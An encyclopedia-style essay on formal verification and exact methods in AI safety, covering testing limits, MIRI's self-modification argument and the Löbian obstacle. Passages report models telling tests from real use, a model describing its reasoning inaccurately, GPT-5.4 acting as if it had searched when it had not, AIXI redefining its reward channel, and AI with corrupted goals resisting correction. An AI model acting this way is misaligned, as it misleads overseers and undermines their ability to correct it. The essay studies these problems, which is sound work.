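# Whether AI development should be an exact engineering discipline with formal guarantees

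## Proof, testing and trained AI systems

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. One of its oldest disputes is whether AI development should be an exact engineering discipline with mathematical guarantees of safety. From about 2001, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and the institute he co-founded, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that advanced AI must rest on exact, well-understood methods, with proof wherever possible. They reasoned that a single failure of a powerful enough system might leave nobody able to repair the damage. Critics answered that such precision is unattainable, is the wrong goal, or would come too late, and that engineers learn safety from systems that already work.

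Much of the argument depends on what a proof about a machine can establish. A very small machine is enough to see this.

### A worked example: the dose limit

A patient-controlled infusion pump holds a painkiller and delivers a dose when the patient presses a button. Suppose the hospital's only requirement is that the pump never deliver more than a set limit in a single session. A short program can enforce this by keeping a running total that starts at zero. When the patient requests a dose, the program calculates what the total would be with that dose included. If the result is no higher than the limit, the pump delivers the dose and the program updates the total. Otherwise, nothing happens.

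The requirement that the total T never exceed the limit L is a specification, an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. Proving that the program meets it takes two steps. First, T starts at 0, which is no more than L. Second, if T ≤ L before a request, then T ≤ L after it, because the program adds the dose d to T only if T + d ≤ L, and otherwise leaves T unchanged. So the requirement holds after one request, then after two, and so on. This argument, called induction, covers every sequence of requests, whatever its length, including sequences no tester would think to try.

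Formal verification means proving, usually with machine checking, that a design or program meets its specification in every case covered by the model. The model is a mathematical description of the real thing, such as a whole number that changes by addition. Proofs about real programs can run to thousands of steps, and people make mistakes, so engineers often use a proof assistant, software such as Lean that checks every step with a small trusted program. A model checker does a related job automatically by searching the states a model can reach. The result is a formal guarantee, a mathematical proof that a system meets a stated requirement under stated assumptions.

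The pump's proof depends on many assumptions. T is the dose that the program has ordered, which may differ from the dose in the patient's blood. The motor must push out what the program orders, the drug must have the strength on its label, a power cut must not reset T, and the nurse must have typed the right L. T must also behave like a whole number, and on a cheap chip it may not. A chip that stores T in eight bits can hold only the values 0 to 255, so it stores 256 as 0, 257 as 1, and so on. Suppose the limit is 250 and the patient has already had 240 units. A request for 20 more makes 260, which the chip stores as 4. Since 4 is below 250, the pump delivers the dose, and the patient has had 260 units. Every step of the proof is still valid, but the model did not match the chip. The specification is also incomplete, because a pump that never delivers anything satisfies it.

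In *Safety-Assured Development of the GPCA Infusion Pump Software*, Kim, Ayoub and colleagues (2011) started from 97 safety requirements that the US Food and Drug Administration had provided for pumps of this type. They translated the agency's reference design by hand into a form that a model checker could search, and verified 20 of the requirements, including that the pump gives no extra dose while it tests itself at power-on. They could state another 23 exactly but could not check them, because the design lacked the relevant detail, such as the individual strokes of the pump. They could check a further 31 only on the finished device. The remaining 23 either concerned the pump's surroundings or were too vague, such as the requirement that interruptions at low flow "should be minimal".

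Even some of the requirements the team verified were weaker than the originals. The team did not model the component that calculates how much drug is left, so "sound an alarm when the reservoir is nearly empty" became "sound an alarm when that component signals low volume". Hand-written code connected the verified design to the hardware, so the team also tested the finished pump. Engineers have verified much larger programs, but those proofs have the same kinds of limits.

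MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* recounts similar trouble with the phrase "provably secure" in cryptography. In 1979 Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was at least as hard as factoring large numbers, which mathematicians believe but have not proved to be hard. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the system far more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a chosen message, an attack that Rabin's theorem did not cover. Researchers published a digital signature scheme with a four-page security proof in 2007, and others broke it in 2009 because the proof contained an error. A proof assistant guards against errors in a proof but not against attacks that the specification leaves out.

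### What testing can establish

The obvious alternative to proof is testing, but testing every case is feasible only for tiny machines. In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1969) considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A machine that makes a billion checks a second would finish in about seven months, but every extra bit of input doubles the time. At the same speed, checking all 1.8 × 10^19 or so possible values of a single 64-bit input would take about 585 years. Language models have far more possible inputs, since even a ten-word prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000 words can take about 10^47 forms.

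Testers estimate a system's failure rate from a sample of trials. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials would be (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. Any higher rate would produce at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound when no trial fails. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Winkler, Smith and Fryback describe it as very accurate for large n in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. A thousand trials without a failure support a failure rate below 3 in 1,000, while showing a rate below one in a billion takes about three billion such trials.

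For equipment that runs in real time, this takes too long to be practical. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical target for life-critical systems, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A system that meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours. Running one copy until it fails would take about 1.14 million years, and running 10,000 copies side by side would still take 114. Fixing bugs as they appear does not make the method practical. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the rate at which repairs had improved its reliability. They estimated that its developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that finding the 23rd alone would take some 340,000 years.

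AI developers can test more easily than aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so three billion trials may be feasible, though expensive. It is harder to ensure that the trials resemble future use, which matters because the 3/n bound does not cover kinds of situations missing from the sample. A system may also behave differently when it can tell a test from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had OpenAI's model GPT-5.2 sort records of its own behaviour into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from each conventional test suite as tests, against about 5% of the real conversations.

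Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show a mechanism to be correct while treating it as a black box, and that the only hope is to use its internal structure. His second reason was size. If each of N parts is right with probability p, the whole is right with a probability of something like p^N, so ten thousand parts that are each 99.99% likely to be right give a whole that is right only about 37% of the time. By contrast, Yudkowsky observed in a 2005 message that MIRI quotes, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten if the underlying logic is consistent, because the steps are not independent sources of failure. He was thinking of an AI that rewrites its own code many times, where a small risk at each rewrite would add up.

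### How training differs from programming

Dijkstra could assume that a programmer had put structure into the program. Today's leading AI models are trained, so their behaviour comes from numbers adjusted automatically using data, not from rules written by a programmer.

A language model is in effect one very large formula, arranged in layers of simple units with a number, called a "weight", on each connection between them. Before training, its output is gibberish. Developers feed it text and have it predict the next word, and an algorithm then adjusts the weights to reduce the error. They repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In a further stage, called post-training, they adjust the weights again by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, as judged by people or automatic checks. The developers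 choose the data, the scoring rule and the layout of the network, but they do not set the weights individually or write down the methods that the weights come to encode.

A trained model can do even simple arithmetic by a method no one designed. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how one of the company's Claude models adds 36 and 59. The researchers found two parallel paths, one that estimates the rough size of the sum and another that works out the last digit, which together give 95. When they asked Claude how it had reached the answer, it described the schoolbook procedure of carrying the one, which did not match what they had found inside the model.

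The pump's proof depended entirely on a single line, the check that T + d ≤ L. A trained system is an equally definite mathematical object, since its weights are exact numbers, and the code that multiplies them is fairly short and can be verified by ordinary methods. But the same code would run a harmless model or a harmful one, because the difference is in the weights. The weights contain no line such as "do not deceive the user" for a verifier to start from, and "deceive" has no agreed exact definition. Examining the model's internals helps, but at the time of the addition study Anthropic reported that its method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that people needed a few hours to understand the result even for prompts of a few tens of words.

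### Three demands under one name

People who ask for exactness or guarantees in AI want quite different things, and an objection to one often doesn't apply to another.

The most ambitious demand is for proof that an AI behaves safely in the world. This requires much larger counterparts to the pump's T and L. One is a specification of what counts as harm, and the other is a world model, which describes mathematically how the surroundings respond to the system's actions. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research funder ARIA, David Dalrymple expects that people will eventually be able to build such models, covering the physical and social conditions on which human flourishing depends, and urges them to begin now. MIRI was more cautious than its reputation suggests. Its staff tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly" because nobody can be certain that a specification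 captures everything people care about, or that a complex proof is free of error. Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's early name for an advanced AI designed to benefit people and to stay that way as it changes itself. MIRI thought he had probably meant proofs about an AI's internal structure, not its behaviour in the physical world, although it later added several passages in which he had written of "provably correct" Friendly AI or self-modification without making that clear.

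Proving something about a component or a product of an AI is a much more modest goal. The two-step argument works exactly as before, whether a person, a trustworthy AI or an untrustworthy AI wrote the pump's program. Dalrymple grants that formally verifying fully general AI may be impossible, but expects that people can still use AI to develop specifications and then certifiable solutions for ambitious tasks. The component can also be part of the AI itself. MIRI suggested that designers might make only the top control layer of an early system amenable to formal proof. Such proofs don't make the rest of the system safe, because an AI that has written a flawless pump controller may still do damage in some other way.

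The remaining demand, that developers understand an AI well enough to predict reliably what it will do, requires no theorem. Engineers in many fields work this way, and some set out their evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Williams and colleagues treat prediction before release as a natural benchmark of how well a developer understands a model. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed everything after a user's message, had a new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. When they compared these forecasts with the model's behaviour after release, the forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the true rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was in forecasting how often it would use the browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. This happened 35 times in 100,000 replies,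 21 times as often as forecast.

Such forecasts are weakest on rare disasters. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) proposes estimating how likely each test question is to draw out a bad answer, even when that probability is tiny, and extrapolating from the worst questions in the sample to the worst that a far larger deployment would contain. This method can predict failures that a pass-or-fail count would miss, but it still depends on a sample that resembles later use. A prediction based on knowledge of the mechanism, such as the claim that an eight-bit pump will overdose a patient at 260 units, needs no sample. Advocates of exact methods want that kind of understanding, but no one yet has it for a large trained system as a whole.

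The two sides disagree on three questions. The first is whether anyone can specify safety exactly enough, and model the world accurately enough, for a proof to show that an AI is safe in the real world. The second is whether proofs can scale to systems as large as those developers build. The third is whether developers can learn enough from failures before the first critical try, which is the first time an AI could cause irreversible catastrophe if its aims differed from those its developers intended.

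## The early case for exact methods

The case for exact methods began with a forecast about self-improvement. Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, expected that an AI able to plan in the real world might pass the human level quickly and keep going, since it could rewrite its own software, add hardware and run on transistors much faster than neurons. He therefore ruled out safeguards that would hold only while the AI was weak, including any that relied on its having limited intelligence or false beliefs, or on people being able to restrain it by force. Safety had to depend on the AI's goals instead. An AI with good goals would have no reason to work around its makers, provided that those goals survived every round of rewriting.

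Yudkowsky did not think designers could write down the right action for every situation. He imagined a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on, although both ultimately want fewer accidents. An AI that aimed to reduce accidents would direct cars to whichever side turned out to be safer, even if its programmers had guessed wrong.

Early in the book he describes perfect software, which its designers know to be perfectly reliable for reasons they can explain to non-programmers. He then moves away from that ideal. Even when all the evidence looks good, he writes, a programmer would keep a "professionally paranoid awareness" of the risks. The book also has sections on layered mistake detection and a "flight recorder", safeguards of the kind engineers add when they expect some errors to get through.

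In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky was harsher about inexact methods, listing ways of building AI that he thought would be enough to wipe out the human species. One was to combine a few techniques that work, without necessarily knowing why, into a self-improving system. Another was to let an AI modify itself through a probabilistic process, such as directed evolution, that preserves no fixed target.

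The alternative he had in mind appears most clearly in a message to a mailing list. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Technical definitions of FAI*, defined Friendliness as an invariant that one can prove a self-improving AI obeys. An invariant is a property that stays true through every change, like the infusion pump's rule that T ≤ L. He divided the work into four problems:

1. Describe a class of invariants for which such proofs are possible.
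2. Given one of these invariants, design a self-improving AI that proves it will keep to it.
3. Find a method, itself open to formal checking, for turning a human intention into an invariant.
4. Intend something good.

Solving the first two without the third could be disastrous. Yudkowsky's example was AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which chooses whatever actions bring it the most reward. A self-improving version might provably keep the goal of maximising its "reward channel", but then redefine that channel as a counter inside itself instead of the green button its makers press. The theorem would still hold, but in Yudkowsky's words, "you would have proved something unhelpful".

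He wanted near-certainty about the transistors and the code, but spoke of perhaps 90% confidence in the step from intention to invariant. If a mismatch at that step would be fatal, confidence in the whole design can be no higher than 90%, even with a flawless proof of everything else.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each time an AI rewrites part of itself, the change has the same probability p of permanently corrupting its goals, regardless of what happened before. The goals then survive N changes with probability (1 − p)^N. For small p, this is very nearly e^(−pN), so the probability of survival depends on p multiplied by N.

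If p is one in a million, the goals have a 37% chance of surviving a million changes intact and about one chance in 10^434 of surviving a billion. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion changes, p would have to be around one in 100 billion. Testing could hardly establish a figure that low, because by the rule of three it would take some 300 billion trials without a failure.

In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) wrote that an AI may have to make a million code changes in a row without a catastrophic error. They argued that if a tactic fails in the world, the AI can update its beliefs and try again, but after a change that corrupts its goals, it may no longer be trying to do the same thing.

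In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter for a book on global catastrophes, Yudkowsky (2006) took his remedy from the chip industry. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after shipping it, so its engineers look for proof that the design is right. The number of possibilities grows exponentially, so computers could not find such proofs alone, and mathematicians working alone make mistakes. Instead, a person chooses the next intermediate result, a complex program searches for a formal proof of it, and a simple program checks every step. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might combine these abilities, inventing large improvements to its own code and verifying each one before adopting it.

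If an AI rewrites itself only after proving that the change preserves its goals, every proof relies on the same axioms and the same checker. If those are sound, a billion rewrites are as safe as one. If there is a 10% chance that they are unsound, the chance of survival is still at least 90%, however many rewrites follow. The AI therefore takes this risk once instead of at every rewrite. Transistors do fail at random. Under the 2005 message's proposal, designers would include such failures in the calculation and make sure that no single flipped bit could destroy the system.

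Yudkowsky and colleagues limited the guarantee to what the AI is trying to do. Nobody could have proved by inspecting Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, that it would beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, but an inspection might have shown that it searched for winning positions. Yudkowsky and colleagues thought strong guarantees of this kind might be possible because code runs on a chip, where almost nothing happens by chance, while the outcome of any plan depends on an unpredictable world.

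The comparison with chips has an important weakness. Engineers who verify a multiplier know the right answer for every pair of numbers, but an AI's designers would first have to work out how to express their intentions as an invariant. An AI that relies on its successor's proofs also runs into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a formal system can prove its own soundness.

### Independence, repair and training

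Some critics doubted that any AI could have such guarantees about itself. Fong, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, disputed the claim that a cleanly designed AI could make a billion upgrades in sequence with "deterministic guarantees of correctness". Fong objected that no intelligent system can know how it would react to everything, and that this follows fairly directly from the halting theorem, which rules out a general method for predicting what an arbitrary program will do. Yudkowsky's 2006 chapter contains a good answer. By the same mathematics, nobody can decide in general whether an arbitrary system multiplies numbers, yet engineers build chips that reliably do, because they choose designs they can understand. This answer applies only to an AI that people have designed to be understood.

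A stronger objection is that the errors may not be independent, since real errors often share a cause. A flaw in an AI's method of checking its rewrites would affect many of them, but if the method has no flaw, all of them may be fine. A long run of good rewrites is therefore some evidence that no common flaw exists. But shared causes help the case for inexact methods only if there is a real chance that the remaining risk per step is zero or extremely small, and the proofs were meant to make it that small. Suppose a design is equally likely to have no flaw or to have one that ruins one rewrite in a million. After a billion rewrites, the chance of survival is 50%, all of it from the case in which the design has no flaw.

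The assumption that p stays constant is easier to dispute. If the first change carries a 1% risk and the risk halves with each later change, the total risk can never exceed 2%. If the risk falls more slowly, to 0.5% for the second change, 0.33% for the third and so on, the AI still has about an 81% chance of getting through a billion changes. An AI that became better at checking its own work might reduce its risk at a similar rate without proving anything.

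Probability theory can also provide a lasting guarantee. Let X be a safety score between 0 and 1, and let catastrophe mean that X falls to 0 for good. Suppose that each change, on average, leaves X no lower. Because X can never be more than 1, the chance that it is still above 0 is at least its average value, which is at least its starting value. An AI that starts at 0.95 therefore has at least a 95% chance of never reaching 0, even if many of its individual changes are risky. A series of risky changes does not always end in disaster, but it is hard to find a score with these properties for a real AI.

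The formula also treats corruption as permanent. Suppose a monitor catches 99.9% of bad changes as they happen. That reduces a risk of one in a million per change to one in a billion, but after a billion changes the chance that the goals are intact is again only 37%. If someone can also find and fix old errors, so that a typical error lasts for a thousand changes, then even with p at one in a million the goals are corrupt only about 0.1% of the time, no matter how long the process runs.

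Making such repairs depends on whether the AI would allow them. Yudkowsky and colleagues argued that good goals should tend to be stable, because Gandhi, who does not want to kill people, would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to. The same reasoning applies to bad goals, since a committed murderer would refuse a pill that turned him into Gandhi. An AI with corrupted goals would have a reason to resist correction, so its makers would have to keep the power to overrule it.

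This is why the speed of self-improvement mattered. Yudkowsky debated it with the economist Robin Hanson in late 2008, and MIRI later published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" means a sudden jump in an AI's abilities. Yudkowsky thought that one AI might far surpass the rest of the world before anyone could react. Hanson expected progress to be more gradual and to spread across many projects, which would leave people and other AIs with enough time and power to deal with a faulty one. On Hanson's assumptions, the calculation about permanent errors is a much weaker argument for exact methods.

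Today's training is not much like the process that Yudkowsky described. No one proves that any of the countless small adjustments to a model's weights is harmless. Training works anyway because a scoring rule guides the adjustments, so later ones tend to undo one that made the measured behaviour worse. This process corrects only what the score measures, so a model could drift in some other respect throughout training without being corrected.

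There are also far fewer generations. A developer that replaced its main model three times a year would go through 30 generations in a decade. With a 1% risk of corruption at each, the chance of avoiding corruption throughout would be 74%. That is too low, but developers have time to improve it by examining each new model more carefully. The original argument would be strong again if AI systems designed their own successors faster than people could check them. Even then, the proposed remedy would be hard to apply, because an AI cannot easily prove that a change preserves its goals when nobody knows which of its weights contain them.

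Yudkowsky had not wanted AI to develop in this way. In the 2006 chapter he contrasted civil engineers, who can show that a bridge will carry at least 30 tons, with alchemists, who could not explain why their recipes should produce gold. He thought the early hope that layered neural networks would turn out to be intelligent was closer to alchemy. Much larger networks of that general type now underlie the leading AI models, so the hope was more reasonable than he thought. Another of his warnings has held up better. He feared that researchers would arrive at AI by accumulating algorithms that work, without deeply understanding the combined system, and would believe without good reason that it was friendly.

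### Small targets and unforeseen failures

Corruption matters more if few possible goals are acceptable, and Yudkowsky thought very few were. He pointed out that only an infinitesimal fraction of the ways to arrange the atoms in a Toyota Corolla make a working car. He and his colleagues took a similar view of human values, which they considered extremely complicated, with much of the complexity hidden from introspection. A random change to such values would usually make them worse. If so few goals are acceptable, an imprecise method will probably miss them, and an AI that starts with acceptable goals will probably drift away from them.

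Yet factories hit the Corolla target many times a day. A target's size determines how hard it is to hit at random, and neither factories nor training algorithms work at random. The 2010 paper suggested that an AI might learn human values by observing people and asking them questions, instead of starting with a fixed list. Yudkowsky worried that learning might hit a target close to the intended one. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of an AI trained to make people smile, which ends up filling the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The learning process would have found something that scored very well. The small target is therefore a reason to care about exactly what the AI has learned, but a weaker reason to think that only proof can ensure it learns the right thing.

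Computer security supplied another argument. Unlike a bridge designer, the designer of an encryption system faces people who look for its weakest point, and has to guard against attacks that nobody has thought of yet. Engineers call this way of thinking the security mindset. Yudkowsky's 2001 rule that a design must not rely on the AI's limitations is an early application of it to AI, since an AI much more capable than its makers would have options they had overlooked. Proof is attractive to people who think this way because it covers every case in the model, including those that no one has imagined.

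The usual alternative is to combine several imperfect safeguards. If three monitors each miss one bad action in ten, and their errors are independent, only one bad action in a thousand gets past all three. But if they share a blind spot, a capable AI that finds it gets past all of them. Yudkowsky and colleagues therefore put little weight on a "conscience module" that would hold an AI back against its own preferences, and wanted to build an AI that preferred to be Friendly.

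This is a good argument for caution, but not for proof in particular. The unimagined failures may lie in the proof's assumptions, as they did when Rivest attacked Rabin's "provably secure" cipher. The security mindset also gives no indication of how likely such failures are, so an engineer who adopts it will be as suspicious of a nearly safe system as of a hopeless one.

### The rocket analogy

In 2018 MIRI published a fictional dialogue set in a world that has aeroplanes but lacks Newton's mechanics. Alfonso believes a pilot can reach the Moon by pointing a spaceplane at it and steering along the way. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, replies that nobody yet knows what a path to the Moon looks like. Her institute is trying to work out how fast a cannonball must be fired to circle a perfectly round Earth with no atmosphere.

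Alfonso objects that no one will travel to the Moon by cannon. Beth agrees, but argues that anyone who could plan a soft landing on the Moon would find the cannonball problem easy, so it is alarming that no one can solve it. She wants mathematics to raise the chance of success above roughly zero, not from 99% to 100%. She would give perhaps 85% confidence to a plan that seems certain to work in good conditions, and almost none to a plan that merely sounds as if it might work.

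Beth also values precision because it makes a plan easier to test and correct. The author of a vague plan can answer every criticism by saying that the rocket will not do that. An exact description, even of a much simplified rocket, lets someone else show that the rocket would miss its target, and lets the author try to fix it. Beth is asking mainly for enough understanding to predict what a design will do, rather than for guarantees.

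Alfonso's best point is that a rocket can be steered in flight, and real missions to the Moon did correct their course on the way. Beth accepts this, but warns that steering fins may stop working high above the Earth, so a pilot could make small corrections to a good course but could not rescue a bad one. This is true of rockets, but the analogy cannot settle whether it is also true of AI, which is the question in dispute. Alfonso's method is fine if aligning an AI is more like flying an aeroplane across a valley.

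In a 2023 interview, Yudkowsky also used rockets to argue that his own mistakes about AI were unlikely to make the problem easier than he thought. People who build a rocket for the first time will be wrong about something, he said, but it would be surprising if their mistake made it go twice as high on half the fuel. The AI researcher Quintin Pope called this a bad analogy, partly because outside observers quite often overestimate how hard a technical problem is. The objection is strong, because a forecaster who lists the obstacles to spaceflight may think of the heat of re-entry but not of heat-resistant tiles, and will then be too pessimistic.

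In Yudkowsky's defence, engineers rarely solve a serious problem by accident without noticing it. His inference is sound when builders have overlooked an obstacle, but he was speaking as a critic, and it is much less convincing when the critic has overlooked a solution.

### What "provable" meant

In a December 2008 post that MIRI later quoted, Yudkowsky called for programmers with strong insight into intelligence to create a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He could see no other way to aim narrowly enough to create a Friendly AI. The proofs were to be about the AI's changes to itself, though some of his wording had encouraged readers to think that he wanted proof of its behaviour in the world.

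Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, denied that proof can give certainty in a 2013 article that recounts the failures of "provably secure" cryptography. He summarised MIRI's message as being that a design might work if its makers proved it correct, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work."

On this view, proof is necessary for success but does not ensure it. Muehlhauser's examples from cryptography support the claim that proof is not enough. They do not show that unproved designs always fail, and plenty of unproved software works. To argue that proof is necessary, MIRI had to rely on special features of self-improving AI, namely the compounding of errors and the small target. Muehlhauser's footnote that designers might verify only the top control layer softened the demand further, since the part needing proof could then be small.

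Beth's rule in the 2018 dialogue has the same form as Muehlhauser's, but it requires rigorous reasoning instead of proof. She says a rocket might work if you can "reason rigorously" about why it should work in principle, and definitely won't if you can't. She says she is not asking for a mathematical proof that the rocket will succeed.

By 2022 Yudkowsky would accept a powerful AI with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people, and he no longer cared how its makers achieved this. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster, he wrote that he was not asking for "provable" alignment or absolute certainty. He thought that almost all the difficulty lay in getting from near-certain extinction to any real chance of survival, and that a team that managed this could probably bring the risk below 5% with slightly more effort.

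Yudkowsky did not expect the solution to be elaborate. He thought a textbook from a hundred years in the future might contain simple ideas that would let people build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compared this to a change in neural networks, where researchers spent decades using a complicated and fragile function in each unit before finding that max(x, 0), which replaces negative numbers with zero, worked much better. But he warned that nobody had the textbook, and that people would have to get the answer right on the first critical try.

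*Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, a page in the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answers "No." It argues that proving a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, because any such proof depends on assumptions about the physical world that may be false. It also argues that meeting this standard would probably not be worthwhile even if it were possible, and that society should take justified risks.

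Some of this is clarification, since Yudkowsky had never expected a theorem about everything an AI would do in the world. But his view also changed. In 2008 he saw no route to Friendly AI without provable self-modification, and in 2022 he would have taken any route that worked. He still believed throughout that a powerful AI will go wrong by default if its makers do not understand it, and that they may have no chance to correct the mistake.

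The practical advice changed more than the diagnosis. In 2006 Yudkowsky thought people could succeed if they built AI as "the exact application of an exact art". In 2010 he and his colleagues thought a treaty to restrict AI would be too hard to enforce, and worked on Friendly AI instead. The 2025 supplement compares AI development to a car heading for a cliff and advises stopping. That advice does not require showing that exact methods are feasible, but it depends much more heavily on the claim that the inexact methods now in use will fail.

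## The mathematical research programme and its results

In 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself MIRI and made technical research its main work. Until then it had mostly written for the public and helped run conferences, according to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded it. The new research began with Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite would preserve its goals. The simplest form of this proposal doesn't work, because an AI following it could not approve even an exact copy of itself.

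### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and his colleague Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013). An agent "tiles" if it is willing to build a successor with the same goals and the same way of making decisions, which would then be willing to build another, like a pattern repeating across a floor.

Suppose an agent, A, runs a boiler with the goal that it never explodes. A takes an action only if it has proved in a theory T that the action is safe. T is a fixed set of axioms that covers ordinary arithmetic and describes the boiler. A is considering handing the boiler over to B, which follows the same rule and uses the same T but finds proofs faster.

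A's rule lets it build B only if it can prove that doing so is safe. It cannot check B's future actions one by one, because the reason for building B is that B will think of actions that A has not. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called this the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. A theory of trust between agents must allow for a successor whose choices its maker cannot predict. So A has to reason about B in general terms, and the natural argument runs like this:

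1. B will take an action only if T proves that the action is safe.
2. If T proves that an action is safe, it is safe.
3. So every action B takes will be safe.

A can establish the first step by reading B's program. For the second, A would have to show, within T, that every proof T allows has a true conclusion, including proofs that no one has found yet. This goes beyond how A already uses T, since A acts on a conclusion only after finding its proof.

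The logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that this is impossible. For any statement φ, if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T already proves φ. This follows from Gödel's theorem that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" but does not prove φ. Then adding "φ is false" to T gives a consistent theory, T′. Since T′ can prove everything T can, it also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". Because φ is false in T′, T′ proves that T does not prove φ. This is equivalent to proving that T′ is consistent, so T′ would prove its own consistency, which Gödel ruled out.

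In A's case, φ is "action b is safe". A can show that T is reliable about b only if T already proves that b is safe. For every other action the second step fails, so A refuses to build B, although B reasons exactly as A does.

An agent can approve a successor that uses a weaker theory than its own. Let T₀ be the basic axioms, and let each subsequent theory Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus the axiom that whatever Tₙ proves is true. An agent using T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀, but the sequence has no weaker theory for a further successor. Starting from T₁₀₀₀ allows a thousand successors, but each can prove less than its parent, while self-improvement is meant to make each one more capable.

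The obstacle is a defect in one proposed safeguard and does not in itself make AI more dangerous, because an AI that must prove its axioms sound before each rewrite will stop rewriting itself. An AI that accepted successors on good evidence, as an employer hires a new engineer, would avoid the obstacle but would again run a small risk at every rewrite.

### Ways around it

Benya Fallenstein, who later joined MIRI, found a way for every generation to keep the same theory. The theory includes a symbol k, which stands for an unspecified whole number. An extra axiom states that if k is above zero and the theory proves something about k, then the same thing is true of k − 1. Suppose A must show that building B is safe for the next k steps. Building B takes one step, and B then takes only actions that the theory proves safe for k steps. By the axiom, those actions are safe for at least k − 1 steps,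 which is all A needs.

The axiom is sound, by the same kind of induction that worked for the infusion pump. When k is 0, the axiom is trivially true, so everything the theory proves is true for that value of k. That makes the axiom true when k is 1, which makes it true when k is 2, and so on. A person outside the system can therefore conclude that the boiler is safe for any number of steps, but A cannot, because Löb's theorem still applies to it.

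*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) offers a simpler solution, in which the successor, B, only looks for proofs and A does the acting. A then has to trust B's judgement about one particular action, not about everything B might conclude. This could mean making part of the machine's code impossible to rewrite. The drawback is that the oldest and least capable part of the system keeps control. Today's developers do something similar when they let a model write code for its successor but decide for themselves what to train and release.

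Logicians have continued to look for systems without the problem. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief, which underlie most models of agents in game theory and philosophy, become inconsistent once an agent can form sentences about its own beliefs. The paper presents two replacements that avoid the inconsistency.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff left two larger problems open. One is how to handle probability, since real agents can seldom prove that an action is safe and can at best judge that it very likely is. A valid proof stays valid whatever else one learns, so a simple trusted program can check proofs that an untrusted program suggests. But probabilities can fall when new facts arrive, so an untrusted program could mislead the checker by passing on only the facts that support its plan.

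The other problem is limited computing power. An agent that cannot examine every option cannot reliably pick the best one. If it settles for any option that is good enough, it may accept a successor much worse than one it could have built. Yudkowsky said in the discussion of the paper that it did not even partly solve either problem.

Löb's theorem has also been used to show that programs can cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Suppose a program defects unless it finds a proof, of length at most k, that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of this program will cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. To see why, let φ be the statement "this program cooperates with its copy". If φ has a short enough proof, both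 copies find it and cooperate, so φ is true. Löb's theorem applies to self-fulfilling statements of this kind, so φ is provable.

Ordinary provability puts no limit on the length of a proof, so a real program needs a version of the theorem with bounded proof length. Andrew Critch supplied one in work that MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces one of Critch's assumptions about how efficiently a system can check its own proofs with a weaker, proven bound, and shows that the two copies still cooperate once k is large enough. The result applies to agents with limited resources, but it concerns cooperation between programs that can read each other's code, not the safety of either program.

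### Infinite chess players

Yudkowsky conceded that the tiling paper was very far from how a realistic AI would work, but defended it by comparison with chess. A machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly by listing every possible game and working backwards from the endings. Knowing this is far from enough to build Deep Blue, but he argued that someone who could not describe the unlimited player would be too confused about chess to design a real chess program. He added that nobody could be certain that self-modifying AI was similar.

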